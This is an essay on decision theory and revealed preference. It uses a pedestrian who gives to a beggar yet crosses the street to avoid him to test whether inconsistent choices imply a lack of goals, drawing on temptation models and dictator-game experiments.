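# Does goal-directed behaviour require coherent preferences? The example of crossing the street to avoid a beggar

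## The beggar, the pedestrian and the claim to be tested

A pedestrian passes the same beggar most mornings. Whenever the beggar asks for a coin, the pedestrian gives him one. But when the pedestrian sees him from far enough away, he crosses the street to avoid being asked. The example bears on whether an agent can have goals if his preferences do not fit together, a question shared by decision theory (the study of how agents choose and how they ought to), economics and the philosophy of action.

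Economists and decision theorists usually describe an agent by a single ranking of his options, and assume that he takes the highest-ranked one he can get. The pedestrian is hard to describe this way. Giving the beggar a coin suggests that he would rather the beggar had the money, but crossing the street to avoid him suggests the opposite. Someone who watched the pedestrian for a month might decide that there is no one thing he wants, and perhaps that it was a mistake to say he wanted anything.

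That conclusion needs three steps:

1. The pedestrian's two actions conflict.
2. Conflicting actions show that an agent's preferences are incoherent.
3. An agent with incoherent preferences has no goals.

We can call them the conflict step, the incoherence step and the no-goals step. They can fail separately. If giving and crossing do not conflict, the pedestrian's behaviour is not evidence of incoherent preferences, though some other agent's still might be. If the no-goals step is false, even a person with circular preferences may have goals.

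### Preferences and goals

An agent prefers one option to another when they rank it higher. On mornings when the beggar is out, for example, the pedestrian prefers the far pavement to the near one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective, meaning that they belong to somebody, and comparative, which separates them from plain desires, since someone can want a coffee without preferring it to anything. Philosophers usually also define preference so that nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at once.

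Separate preferences form a single ranking if they are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the pedestrian's preferences are transitive, and he would rather walk home by the canal than through the market, and through the market than along the main road, then he would also rather walk by the canal than along the main road. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The pedestrian's preferences are incomplete if he can neither rank giving his coin to the beggar above or below giving it to the busker opposite, nor consider the two equally good.

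Coherent preferences fit together as one ranking, with no cycles and, on the stricter definition, no gaps. The stricter definition is demanding, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can choose his favourite of five things without ranking the other four. Some gaps close once a person thinks harder or learns more, but others may never close. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

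A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. The pedestrian might, for example, want the beggar to have a hot meal, whatever he gets out of it. An instrumental action is one that an agent takes because it serves something else he values. Crossing the street is instrumental because the pedestrian has no interest in the other pavement as such. Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. If the beggar moves to the other side, the pedestrian stays where he is or crosses back. An observer who recorded only the crossings, and not the beggar's position, would see the pedestrian cross from left to right on Monday and from right to left on Tuesday, and might think him indecisive.

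That definition of goal-directed behaviour includes neither a ranking nor a mind, so the no-goals step is not true by definition, and anyone who uses it must argue for it.

### What a choice reveals

Economists have long worried about how hard preferences are to observe. The founders of modern consumer theory in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, explained what people buy by utility, which they understood as a quantity of felt pleasure. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes the later history as a series of attempts to base the theory more firmly on observation. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should make do with comparisons of better and worse. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and used only rankings, though economists still could not directly observe the rankings in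 consumers' heads.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start afresh, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to derive economists' results about demand from restrictions on observable choices. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, his likely motive was that economists widely thought utility could not be measured, and he inferred that a science built on it had shaky empirical foundations.

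This grew into the idea of revealed preference, a preference inferred from what an agent chooses when other options were available. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the inference for a shopper. If she buys one bundle of goods although she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Similarly, a pedestrian on the far pavement reveals a preference for it over the near one only if the near one was open to him. If the police had taped off the near pavement, his route would not be evidence that he preferred the far one.

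Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is a rule of consistency for such choices. It says that an agent who chooses A while B is available never chooses B while A is available. Suppose that a roll and a coffee cost one euro each, and that the pedestrian buys four rolls and one coffee in a week, for five euros. He could have bought two rolls and two coffees for four. The next week a coffee costs three euros, and he buys two rolls and two coffees for eight euros, although four rolls and one coffee would have cost seven. He has broken the axiom, because each week he could have afforded the bundle he chose in the other week. An observer can tell this from the receipts, without asking him what he enjoys.

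The weak axiom is closely tied to coherence. Let c(M) be the option an agent picks from a menu M, the set of options open to him. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, note that for an agent who always picks exactly one option, the axiom is equivalent to this condition: if a smaller menu N taken from M still contains c(M), then c(N) = c(M). In other words, removing options he would not have picked does not change his pick. He meets this condition on every menu that can be made from a finite set of options if and only if there is a ranking from which he always picks the top available option.

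Real records of people's choices are incomplete. A person offered only pairs may choose A over B, B over C and C over A without breaking the weak axiom, because no pair is offered twice. (If he is then offered all three together, any choice will break it.) In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker addressed this by adding a strong axiom, which rules out circles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat considered the data researchers actually have, a finite list of purchases, and found the exact condition, slightly weaker than Houthakker's, under which some utility function fits the list. Utility, which once meant a feeling, here means an assignment of numbers to options in which the preferred option gets the higher number.

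All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent chose, which can be hard to establish. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, considers someone who picks an apple over a banana. She may like apples better, want to leave the banana for somebody else, or take whatever is on the left. An observer who records only "apple" may misread her preferences. But if he records everything she could conceivably care about, including the day of the week and the city, no option appears twice and no two choices can contradict each other. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with, which is false of most people. Schwarz knows of no good solution. The conflict step has the same problem, because whether the pedestrian's giving contradicts his crossing depends on how finely one describes his options.

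### A state of mind or a summary of choices

People also disagree about what a preference is. On the mental view, it is a state of mind that, together with the agent's beliefs, causes choices. On the behavioural view, it is a summary of choices, so "the pedestrian prefers the far pavement" just means that he takes it, in certain circumstances, when the near one is open to him. Most philosophers of economics have held the mental view. Many economists lean towards the behavioural one, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have written that standard economics does not address mental processes.

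Beck sets out the two usual objections to the behavioural reading. The first is that a choice alone doesn't identify a preference, because the choice also depends on what the person believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi that she has mistaken for avocado cream, anyone who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. The second is that economists often explain a choice as caused by a preference, and if the preference simply is the choice, the explanation amounts to "she chose it because she chose it".

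Defenders of the behavioural reading reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics, which need not mean what it does in conversation, and that a belief can count as one of the circumstances of a choice. The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that counting beliefs this way brings back the psychology that the behavioural reading was meant to exclude.

Johanna Thoma offers a more interesting defence. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee on an ordinary day and tea before an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ranking, the theorist has to treat "coffee on a day without a meeting" as a separate option. Thoma sees little evidence that people form such specific attitudes before they choose. On an ordinary day the woman just likes the taste of coffee. If so, the rankings in economic models are not states of mind that anybody has. Beck answers that a preference could be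 whatever inner mechanism makes her choose coffee on one day and tea on the other, whether or not she is aware of it. This is a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the causal role it plays. On this view, preferences can cause choices even if people can't state them.

Rubinstein and Salant keep both notions and show how much they can differ. They imagine a man who knows clearly what makes him happy but always picks what makes him least happy, because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so a ranking can summarise them, but that ranking is the reverse of his real one.

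On the behavioural reading, the incoherence step is close to a definition. Once the observer has settled how to describe the options, choices that break the weak axiom are incoherent preferences, because there is nothing behind the choices that he could be wrong about. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* likewise describes consistency in revealed preference theory as a property of the choices themselves, without reference to a motive.

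On the mental reading, the same step is an inference from an effect to its cause, and it can go wrong. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a gambler who keeps betting that a coin will land on the opposite side from the last flip. It is far more plausible that she thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads, and wants money as other people do, than that she has a peculiar taste for betting on changes. An observer who allows for this false belief can treat her bets as evidence that she wants money.

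The no-goals step changes even more between the two readings. If goals, like preferences, are only patterns in behaviour, the step means that behaviour cannot tend towards an outcome and adjust along the way unless a single ranking summarises it. One could hope to settle that by watching what people do. On the mental reading, the step is about what goes on in a person, and it means that someone whose comparisons do not fit together wants nothing for its own sake.

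A well-known argument concludes that incoherence leaves people worse off, but they could be worse off and still have goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson offered something closer to what the no-goals step needs. He compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If length were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure it with numbers, so we have to interpret "longer than" in a way that makes it transitive, and Davidson thought the same of preference. On this view, if a person's comparisons run in a circle, it is doubtful whether he has preferences at all. But a final value need not be a comparison. A man can want the beggar to eat without having ranked that against anything, so the no-goals step needs a further argument that someone who lacks coherent rankings also lacks wants.

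An argument about the pedestrian can easily switch between two readings of "preference" and "goal". His preferences are easiest to call incoherent if preferences are summaries of choices, while the conclusion that he has no goals is most striking if goals are states of mind. Someone who combines these readings moves from "no ranking summarises what he did" to "he wants nothing", a step that neither reading justifies by itself. The argument has to keep to one reading throughout, and on either reading it has to start by specifying what he was choosing between when he gave the coin and when he crossed the street.

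## The pedestrian's choices written out as preferences

Suppose the pedestrian's utility falls by 1 if he crosses the street, by 2 if he gives the coin, and by 5 if he refuses the beggar to his face, because he would feel guilty.

If we describe the outcomes only by who ends up with the coin, the pedestrian ranks giving above keeping when the beggar asks, because he could keep the coin but gives it away. When he sees the beggar from a distance, he knows he will give the coin away if he stays on the near pavement, and he puts up with a detour to keep it, so he ranks keeping above giving. He seems to hold both rankings at once, which the usual definition of preference does not allow.

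The conflict goes away if the outcome also includes whether the beggar asked him.

| What he does | Who has the coin | Did the beggar ask? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the street | The pedestrian | No | 1 |
| Stays and gives | The beggar | Yes | 2 |
| Stays and refuses | The pedestrian | Yes | 5 |

The pedestrian ranks crossing the street first, giving second and refusing last. From a distance he can do any of the three, so he crosses. Once the beggar has asked, it is too late to cross, so he gives. The phrase "keeping the coin" covers both crossing and refusing, which are his most and least preferred outcomes.

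He will give when asked and cross when he can as long as he dislikes crossing less than giving, and giving less than refusing. The exact numbers hardly matter for this, but they do matter on other mornings. If roadworks raise his dislike of crossing to 3, he should stay where he is and give.

### Choosing a street as choosing a menu

We can also leave the outcomes as simply giving and keeping, and suppose that the pedestrian cares which menu of options he faces. On the near pavement his menu is {give, keep}, and on the far pavement it is {keep}. In standard decision theory, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so adding an option never makes a menu worse, and nobody would accept a loss to remove one. But the pedestrian accepts a loss of 1 when he crosses the street to remove the option of giving.

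*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models people who behave this way. Its example is someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch, knows she will crave a hamburger at noon, and therefore goes to a vegetarian restaurant. She still has a complete and transitive ranking of menus. The theory relaxes the rule for combining them. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the standard rule ranks a menu with everything from both equal to A. The relaxed rule lets the combined menu rank anywhere from A down to B, including level with either.

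Together with two technical conditions familiar from expected utility theory, this is equivalent to valuing a menu A by the formula

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u is the commitment ranking, which measures how good an option is when there is no alternative to it, and v measures how tempting it is. At noon she picks whatever has the highest u + v. If that is not the most tempting thing on the menu, the difference in v is what self-control costs her.

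The pedestrian fits the formula if giving takes the place of the hamburger. Suppose keeping the coin has a u of 2 and a v of 0, and giving it has a u of 0 and a v of 5. In front of the beggar, keeping scores 2 and giving scores 5, so he gives. The near pavement is worth 5 − 5 = 0 to him, and the far one is worth 2. Crossing subtracts 1, which still leaves him with 1, so he crosses. If he stayed and refused, he would end up with 2 − 5 = −3. Compared with keeping the coin unasked, giving is 2 worse and refusing is 5 worse, which matches the figures in the table.

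In earlier models of temptation, beginning with Robert Strotz's in 1955, a person's preferences change over time. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model they stay the same, so the pedestrian need not change from thrifty at the corner to generous two minutes later.

*Ashamed to be Selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2008) studies someone who divides something between himself and a recipient. He first chooses his menu of options unobserved, then picks from it while the recipient watches. He has a selfish ranking and a norm of fairness, and he may feel shame if he acts selfishly when a fairer option is available. *Temptation and Guilt* (Noor and Ren, 2022) explains that this is a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, with u as the selfish ranking and v as the norm. The pedestrian's numbers all stay the same, but the 5 now represents the shame of refusing instead of the effort of resisting an urge.

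In both models he would rather keep his coin. If giving is a temptation, his gift is a lapse, like eating the hamburger. If he gives out of shame, he recognises a norm that calls for a gift and cares how he looks to the beggar. Dillenberger and Sadowski also identify a condition under which shame can look like altruism, so an observer who saw only his gifts might think him generous.

Noor and Ren think the pedestrian may sincerely believe that he should give. They mention, as anecdotal evidence, that people who give to beggars may also cross the street to avoid them. In their model, such people sincerely believe that they should give but are tempted to keep the money. They are also tempted to cross the street, because that lets them keep the money without facing the beggar and feeling guilty.

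For example, suppose that by the pedestrian's own standards, giving the coin is better than keeping it by 5, but keeping it is more tempting by 4. Face to face with the beggar, he gives, because 5 is more than 4. From the corner, his standards favour staying by only 1, because giving is worth 5 but resisting the temptation to keep the coin will take away 4. Crossing is more tempting than staying by 4. In the simplest version of the model, he adds these up and crosses, even at a loss of 1, and feels guilty about it.

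Noor and Ren argue that the escape from guilt should be treated as a temptation. If the pedestrian approved of escaping in this way, they reason, he should also approve of binding himself to something slightly worse than keeping the coin, even though both options on the menu he is avoiding are better than that. They find this implausible. But someone who thinks guilt is a real harm, worth a small loss to avoid, might accept it.

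How best to help him depends on which model is right. If giving is a lapse, he is better off with an easy crossing. On Noor and Ren's account, the crossing tempts him into doing what he himself thinks worse, so a barrier down the middle of the road might do him good. They suggest a test that relies on temptation weakening when the choice is made further in advance. Their pedestrian, deciding in March where to walk in June, should choose the beggar's street. A man for whom giving is the temptation should plan to avoid that street, in March as well as on the day.

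### What crossing might be for

Crossing the street could serve at least six aims.

- He wants to keep his money. This explains why he crosses, but it takes guilt, shame or something similar to explain why he gives when asked.
- He wants to avoid guilt, because a refusal would trouble him whether or not anybody saw it.
- He wants to avoid pressure. He dislikes the request itself, and would dislike it even if the coin cost him nothing.
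- He wants to escape an obligation. He thinks that he owes the beggar a coin if he comes close, and otherwise owes him nothing.
- He is saving for better causes. He believes that a charity abroad would do more with the money, but can't bring himself to tell the beggar so.
- He wants to be safe. The beggar frightens him, and he hands over the coin for the same reason that he crosses the street.

An obligation that ends at the opposite kerb may sound absurd, and Alexander (2013), in *Newtonian Ethics*, treats it as a joke. He proposes that morality is a form of gravity, so that other people's claims on us weaken with the square of their distance. Suppose that a dollar is worth ten times as much to a beggar as to you, and that your wallet is one metre from your brain. If you pass one metre from her, her claim to the dollar is ten times as strong as yours. At two metres it is 2.5 times as strong,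 at three metres 1.1 times, and at four metres yours is stronger. You may therefore keep to the far edge of a pavement at least four metres wide, but on a narrower one you have to cross the street. A reader asked in the comments whether he should feel guilty for crossing on purpose, and Noor and Ren would expect him to feel guilty.

In *More Drowning Children*, Alexander argues that physical distance cannot be what matters. If a surgeon is using a remote-controlled robot to operate on a patient in China, and a student in the operating room there starts to choke, the surgeon should obviously use the robot to save him. Alexander finds a better description of people's intuitions in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), an essay by the blogger Jaibot. On this view, people become responsible for a problem by noticing it or "touching" it in some other way, and can avoid that responsibility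 by staying clear of it.

Alexander then imagines that you inherit a cabin on a river that carries a drowning child past it every hour or so. For $525, a man with a truck will move the cabin out of earshot. The same sum would cure the sick niece of a friend of your wife's sister. If obligations come only from coming into contact with a problem, you can escape yours by paying for the truck, though this helps nobody. Alexander thinks that the Copenhagen view describes much of how people judge one another, but that living by it would be a gigantic error because its rules are essentially rules for looking good.

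The pedestrian may well be wrong about ethics, but his preferences can still be coherent. If he believes that he owes nothing to a beggar he hasn't come near, crossing the street is a sensible way to avoid an obligation.

Alexander expects people to excuse someone who ignores the thirty-seventh child to float past the cabin, but not someone who ignores the only drowning child in his home town. The pedestrian meets the same beggar most mornings, so his guilt at refusing might wear off in the same way. If it fell from 5 to 1.5, he would still cross when he could, but he would refuse if the beggar caught him. If it fell below 1, he would walk straight past and refuse.

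### The objection that anyone can look consistent

Adding "whether the beggar asked" to the outcomes made the pedestrian's preferences consistent, but a similar addition could make anyone's preferences consistent. The philosopher John Broome made this objection with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018) describes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences are circular. He replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward, so it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He now has four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them are no longer circular. If people can always divide outcomes this way, the requirement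 that preferences be transitive doesn't rule out any choices.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. (In a variant, Maurice may divide outcomes as finely as he likes but must be indifferent between them unless there is a good reason to prefer one.) The pedestrian satisfies the rule, because a refusal may hurt the beggar and leaves the pedestrian feeling guilty, and it is reasonable to mind either. A man who distinguished between keeping a coin on odd dates and keeping it on even dates would break the rule.

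The rule only works if somebody says which preferences are reasonable. This is a problem for followers of David Hume, who hold that reason only requires a person's preferences to fit together. Hume himself wrote that a man could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. Broome concludes that Hume's followers must either give up this view or accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices.

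James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he cares about the alternative he turned down. If he does, his preferences may be rational, but if he simply never noticed that they are circular, they are irrational. Dreier's formal version of this test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering. Mamou responds with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as defensible as his, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass the test.

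Dreier's question is more useful than Broome's rule for an argument about goals. Broome wanted to know whether Maurice is rational, but the no-goals step is about what the pedestrian values, and people can value things for no good reason. If he cares about the date on which he gives, the date belongs in the description.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that looking for consistency in choices alone is confused, because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket and takes nothing, though she would have taken that apple if there had been another beside it. Her choices violate the weak axiom and most other standard consistency conditions, but they make sense once we know that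 she is polite.

Menus can affect choices for other reasons too. In a 1957 example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. He may take the frogs' legs as a sign that the cook is skilled.

The pedestrian is more like the guest, because keeping a coin is unkind only if somebody has asked for it. If Sen is right, an observer who has only a record of gifts and crossings can't tell whether those choices conflict or are consistent. The conflict step therefore needs some evidence about the pedestrian's motives.

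Hudík notes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another, and that they rely on intuition and their skill at modelling.

### What he thought he was choosing

The philosopher Daniel Hausman is the best-known critic of revealed preference's omission of beliefs, which is the problem in the example of Sam and the wasabi. The pedestrian could make a similar mistake if he took a man waiting for a bus to be a beggar and crossed the street to avoid him. His crossing would not show that he dislikes walking past commuters.

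Thoma allows for such mistakes by requiring that the options be described in a way that is consistent with the agent's beliefs about them. Under that description, the pedestrian chose between the far pavement and a pavement with a beggar on it, so his crossing can still count as revealing a preference.

Schwarz objects that beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the man will ask him for money. Staying then costs him 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, which is less than the cost of crossing, so he stays. If he thinks the chance is 60 per cent, staying costs 1.2 and he crosses. His preferences are the same on both mornings, and it would be a mistake to read a change of heart into his route. (Here the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.)

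Leonard Savage's version of decision theory handles this by treating each option as a gamble, with one outcome if the man asks and another if he doesn't. But someone still has to decide what the outcomes are, so this does not answer the objection about Maurice.

A preference that only summarises behaviour can explain some things better than a psychological one. Vredenburgh, in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that it can do so when different psychological mechanisms produce the same disposition to choose, if we accept that a general property can explain more than the particular mechanisms behind it. On a busy street, some people may cross out of guilt, others out of shame, and others because they know they are easily persuaded to give. A shopkeeper who wonders why fewer people pass her window when the beggar is there only needs to know that they prefer a short detour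 to meeting him.

A man who crosses out of guilt and a man who crosses to keep himself from giving out of pity want different things. The shopkeeper can ignore this difference, but someone asking about the pedestrian's goals needs to account for it.

### What he would do on other mornings

The best reply to the charge that anyone can look consistent is that a value must not only fit the choices that suggested it but also predict what the person would do in different circumstances, or if he knew something he doesn't know now. "He likes to cross on the third, the ninth and the fourteenth" may fit last month's record perfectly, but we can't use it to predict whether he would cross on a morning when the beggar is asleep.

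The six aims do affect what the pedestrian would do on such mornings. Suppose that one day a friend promises to refund any coin the pedestrian gives, on another the beggar is asleep, and on a third a guard stands nearby while the beggar asks as usual. In the simplest case, where the pedestrian has only one of the aims, we should expect roughly the following.

| Why he crosses | A friend refunds the coin | The beggar is asleep | A guard stands nearby |
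|---|---|---|---|
| To keep his money | Stays | Stays | Crosses |
| To avoid guilt at refusing | Stays | Stays | Crosses |
| To avoid pressure | Crosses | Stays | Crosses |
| To escape an obligation that comes with being near | Stays | Crosses | Crosses |
| To save for better causes | Stays | Stays | Crosses |
| To be safe | Crosses | Stays | Stays |

Saving money, avoiding guilt and supporting better causes would all lead to the same behaviour on all three mornings, so telling them apart takes other evidence. If the pedestrian prefers better causes, his bank statements should show donations. One reader of *Newtonian Ethics*, for example, commented that she passes beggars by and sends money overseas. Money and guilt are harder to separate because the pedestrian in the original example needs both motives. He would refuse the beggar if he felt no guilt, and he would have no reason to cross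 if he didn't mind losing the coin. Researchers have looked for some of these differences in laboratory games and fundraising campaigns.

Prediction does not fully answer the objection. Every entry in the table assumes something about what else the pedestrian wants and believes, and when a prediction fails, the observer can add another feature to the outcome. If the pedestrian unexpectedly crosses to avoid a sleeping beggar, the observer can suggest that he worries the man will wake up. There is no rule for when to stop adding features, but an explanation that keeps needing new ones is not much better than the list of dates.

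Once the observer settles on a description, the pedestrian's preferences can turn out to be incoherent, though giving when asked and crossing when he can is not evidence of this. Suppose the observer distinguishes only three outcomes, and finds that the pedestrian would rather cross than give, rather give than refuse, and rather refuse than cross. No ranking fits those preferences. Or suppose that on Monday the pedestrian makes a detour with an inconvenience of 3 to avoid giving a coin, and on Tuesday, with the same coin and the same beggar, he stays and gives even though crossing has an inconvenience of only 1. Unless something else changed overnight, that would be evidence of incoherent preferences.

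## The dictator game: consistent giving and paying to leave

Economists study motives like the pedestrian's with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money, often $10, and lets her divide it with a stranger, the receiver, who has no say and cannot retaliate. The two usually stay anonymous and play only once. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports that dictators in earlier experiments gave away between 20 and 30 per cent on average, and that often a majority gave something.

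A laboratory experiment leaves out much of what makes a beggar hard to refuse, such as his face and voice. But it lets the experimenter change the price of a gift, or what the receiver knows, while keeping everything else the same.

### Do gifts fit a ranking?

Any single gift is consistent with some ranking of preferences, so a test of consistency needs several choices by the same person. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller had each person make several choices and varied how much a gift cost the giver.

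Suppose a dictator receives ten tokens in each of two rounds. In the first round a token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she gives it away. She keeps nine, which leaves her with $9 and the receiver with $2. In the second round a token is worth $2 if she keeps it and $1 if she gives it away. She keeps one, which leaves her with $2 and the receiver with $9.

She was generous only in the second round, when each dollar she gave cost her $2 instead of 50 cents. No ranking of the divisions fits both choices if she likes money for herself or for the receiver and dislikes it for neither. In the first round she could have kept two tokens and given eight, leaving $2 for herself and $16 for the receiver, which is better than the division she chose in the second. In the second round she could have kept five and given five, leaving $10 for herself and $5 for the receiver, which is better than the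 division she chose in the first.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such pairs of choices, as well as longer cycles. Let xᵢ be the division she chooses in round i. It is directly revealed preferred to another chosen division xⱼ if she could have afforded xⱼ in round i, and strictly so if xⱼ would have left her with tokens to spare. If x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂ and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is indirectly revealed preferred to x₃, and the same holds for longer chains. GARP requires that if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or indirectly, then xⱼ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ. In the example, she breaks the axiom because each division would have cost only 6.5 of her ten tokens in the round in which she chose the other.

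This is the condition that Afriat found. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, give his theorem in its modern form, in which three statements about a finite set of choices are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. Some utility function fits them all, and it is non-satiated, meaning that a slight improvement is always possible.
3. Some utility function fits them all, and it is also continuous, increasing and concave. (Concavity means, roughly, that mixtures are at least as good as the average of the extremes.)

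A researcher can therefore test whether a dictator's choices are consistent without first guessing what she values. A dictator who always keeps everything passes, and so does one who always maximises the total payoff.

Andreoni and Miller (2002) studied 176 dictators, most of whom made eight choices, with between 40 and 100 tokens to divide and a relative price of giving that ranged from a quarter to four. Only 18 violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The dictators' values differed a good deal. Forty kept everything, 25 made choices that fit maximising the total payoff, and 11 made choices that fit raising the smaller of the two payoffs.

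A person making only eight choices has few opportunities to contradict herself. Fisman and colleagues had 76 Berkeley students make fifty choices each by clicking on a graph of the possible divisions, and paid them for one round picked at random. This time only eight students had no violations, and those eight had kept everything in every round.

Most of the violations were small, though, as measured by Afriat's efficiency index. An index of 0.95 means the violations would disappear if every budget shrank by 5 per cent. The dictator with the ten tokens scores 0.65. Of the 76 students, 54 scored above 0.90, and 41 of those scored above 0.95.

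For comparison, Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 dictators who chose at random. All of them violated GARP. Their scores averaged 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. On just eight budgets, however, random choosers averaged 0.91. The Berkeley scores are therefore stronger evidence of consistency than they appear, while the near-perfect record of Andreoni and Miller's dictators is somewhat weaker evidence than it might seem.

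Every Berkeley student who gave anything away made inconsistent choices at least once. If a single violation were enough for the incoherence step, and the no-goals step were true, the only students with goals would be eight who wanted only money. That is hard to believe, especially since Fisman and colleagues could work out fairly well what many of the others wanted. They estimated the values of 45 students who had scored at least 0.80 and were not uniformly selfish. Twenty-two leaned towards increasing the total payoff, 14 leaned towards reducing the gap between the two payoffs, and nine fitted one of three textbook types.

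A fundraising letter can create overlapping budgets outside the laboratory. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to more than 25,000 people asking for donations to a project for disadvantaged children. Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017), in *Testing consumer theory*, compare 18,725 of them, who each received one of five versions of the letter at random. Every version mentioned an anonymous donor with €60,000. In one, he gave the money outright. In the others, he promised to add 50 cents to every euro given, double every gift, double only gifts above €50, or add €20 to any gift. In all, 780 people gave an average of about €97 each.

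A gift of €40 brings the project €60 with either the 50-cent match or the flat €20. The flat sum adds more to smaller gifts, and the match adds more to larger ones. So a donor violates GARP if she gives less than €40 with the match but more than €40 with the flat sum. In each case she could have given the amount she chose in the other case, and the project would have received more from that gift.

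Each person received only one letter, however, so Adena and colleagues could not observe what she would have given in response to another. They predicted this with a statistical model, using her sex, her ticket purchases, whether she lived in Munich, and how people had responded to the other letters. By this method, 88 of 466 donors violate GARP, and at least 80 per cent are consistent.

That figure is an average over very uneven comparisons. Of the 48 donors who gave less than €40 with the match, the model predicts that 46 would have given more than €40 with the flat sum. Adena and colleagues suspect that the flat €20 distorted this comparison by drawing in people who would otherwise have given nothing. When they looked only at people likely to give more than €20 anyway, the number fell from 46 to 23. As a stand-in for the random chooser, they used predictions that ignored which letter a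 person had received. These produced at least as many violations in eight of the ten comparisons. The study is good evidence that gifts respond sensibly to their price across a population, but weaker evidence about any one donor, because half of each comparison is a prediction.

Adena and colleagues also ran 14 tests on whole groups of recipients, and 13 found no conflict with the theory. The exception involved the letter that promised to double gifts above €50, which produced a cluster of donations just over that amount. They suggest that people may have wanted to avoid looking cheap. Such a wish concerns more than how money is distributed, so a test that records only amounts will usually miss it.

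### Leaving with nine dollars

Dana and colleagues gave their dictators a way to leave the game, which they compare to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. Eighty students at Carnegie Mellon University had just finished an unrelated task in a large room. Forty of them then received written instructions to divide $10, in whole dollars, with an anonymous person in the same room. The receiver would later see the instructions and so know what the dictator could have done.

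After the dictators had written down a division, but before the receivers had heard anything, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave the game. If a dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game. Leaving the game didn't let anybody leave the room sooner.

Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9. The experimenters later repeated the game with 21 new dictators and ran a private version with 24 others. In the private version, the receiver would never learn about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift would come with a note thanking him for his time and mentioning an additional payment.

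| Game | Dictators | Decided to give something | Left with $9 | Givers who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Repetition | 21 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Private version | 24 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

In the two ordinary games, then, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to give something took their gift back by leaving.

It is hard to find a ranking of money divisions that would lead anyone to do this. Leaving produces ($9, $0), where the first amount is the dictator's and the second is the receiver's. If she stayed, she could choose ($10, $0) or ($9, $1). If she wants money for herself, ($10, $0) is better than leaving. If she wants the receiver to have some, or dislikes inequality, ($9, $1) is better. Even a spiteful dictator should stay and keep the $10. Leaving is the best option only if she thinks an extra dollar is bad whichever of them gets it.

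Her two choices also violate GARP. Suppose she first wrote down ($7, $3). Choosing ($9, $0) would have cost her only nine of the ten dollars, so under GARP her choice implies that she strictly preferred ($7, $3) to ($9, $0). But when she left, she chose ($9, $0) over ($7, $3).

The contradiction disappears if the outcome includes what the receiver knows. Keeping $9 when the receiver knows he got nothing is then a different outcome from keeping $9 when he suspects nothing. Adding "did the beggar ask?" to the pedestrian's outcomes works the same way, and both changes are open to the objection that anybody can look consistent if outcomes include enough extra features.

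The private version answers much of that complaint, because it tested the extra feature in a way that could have counted against it. If dictators leave to keep the receiver from finding out about the game, they have no reason to pay a dollar to leave when he won't find out anyway. Only one of the 24 dictators left, and all 13 who had decided to give stayed and gave. The groups were small, but the difference from the repetition was statistically significant.

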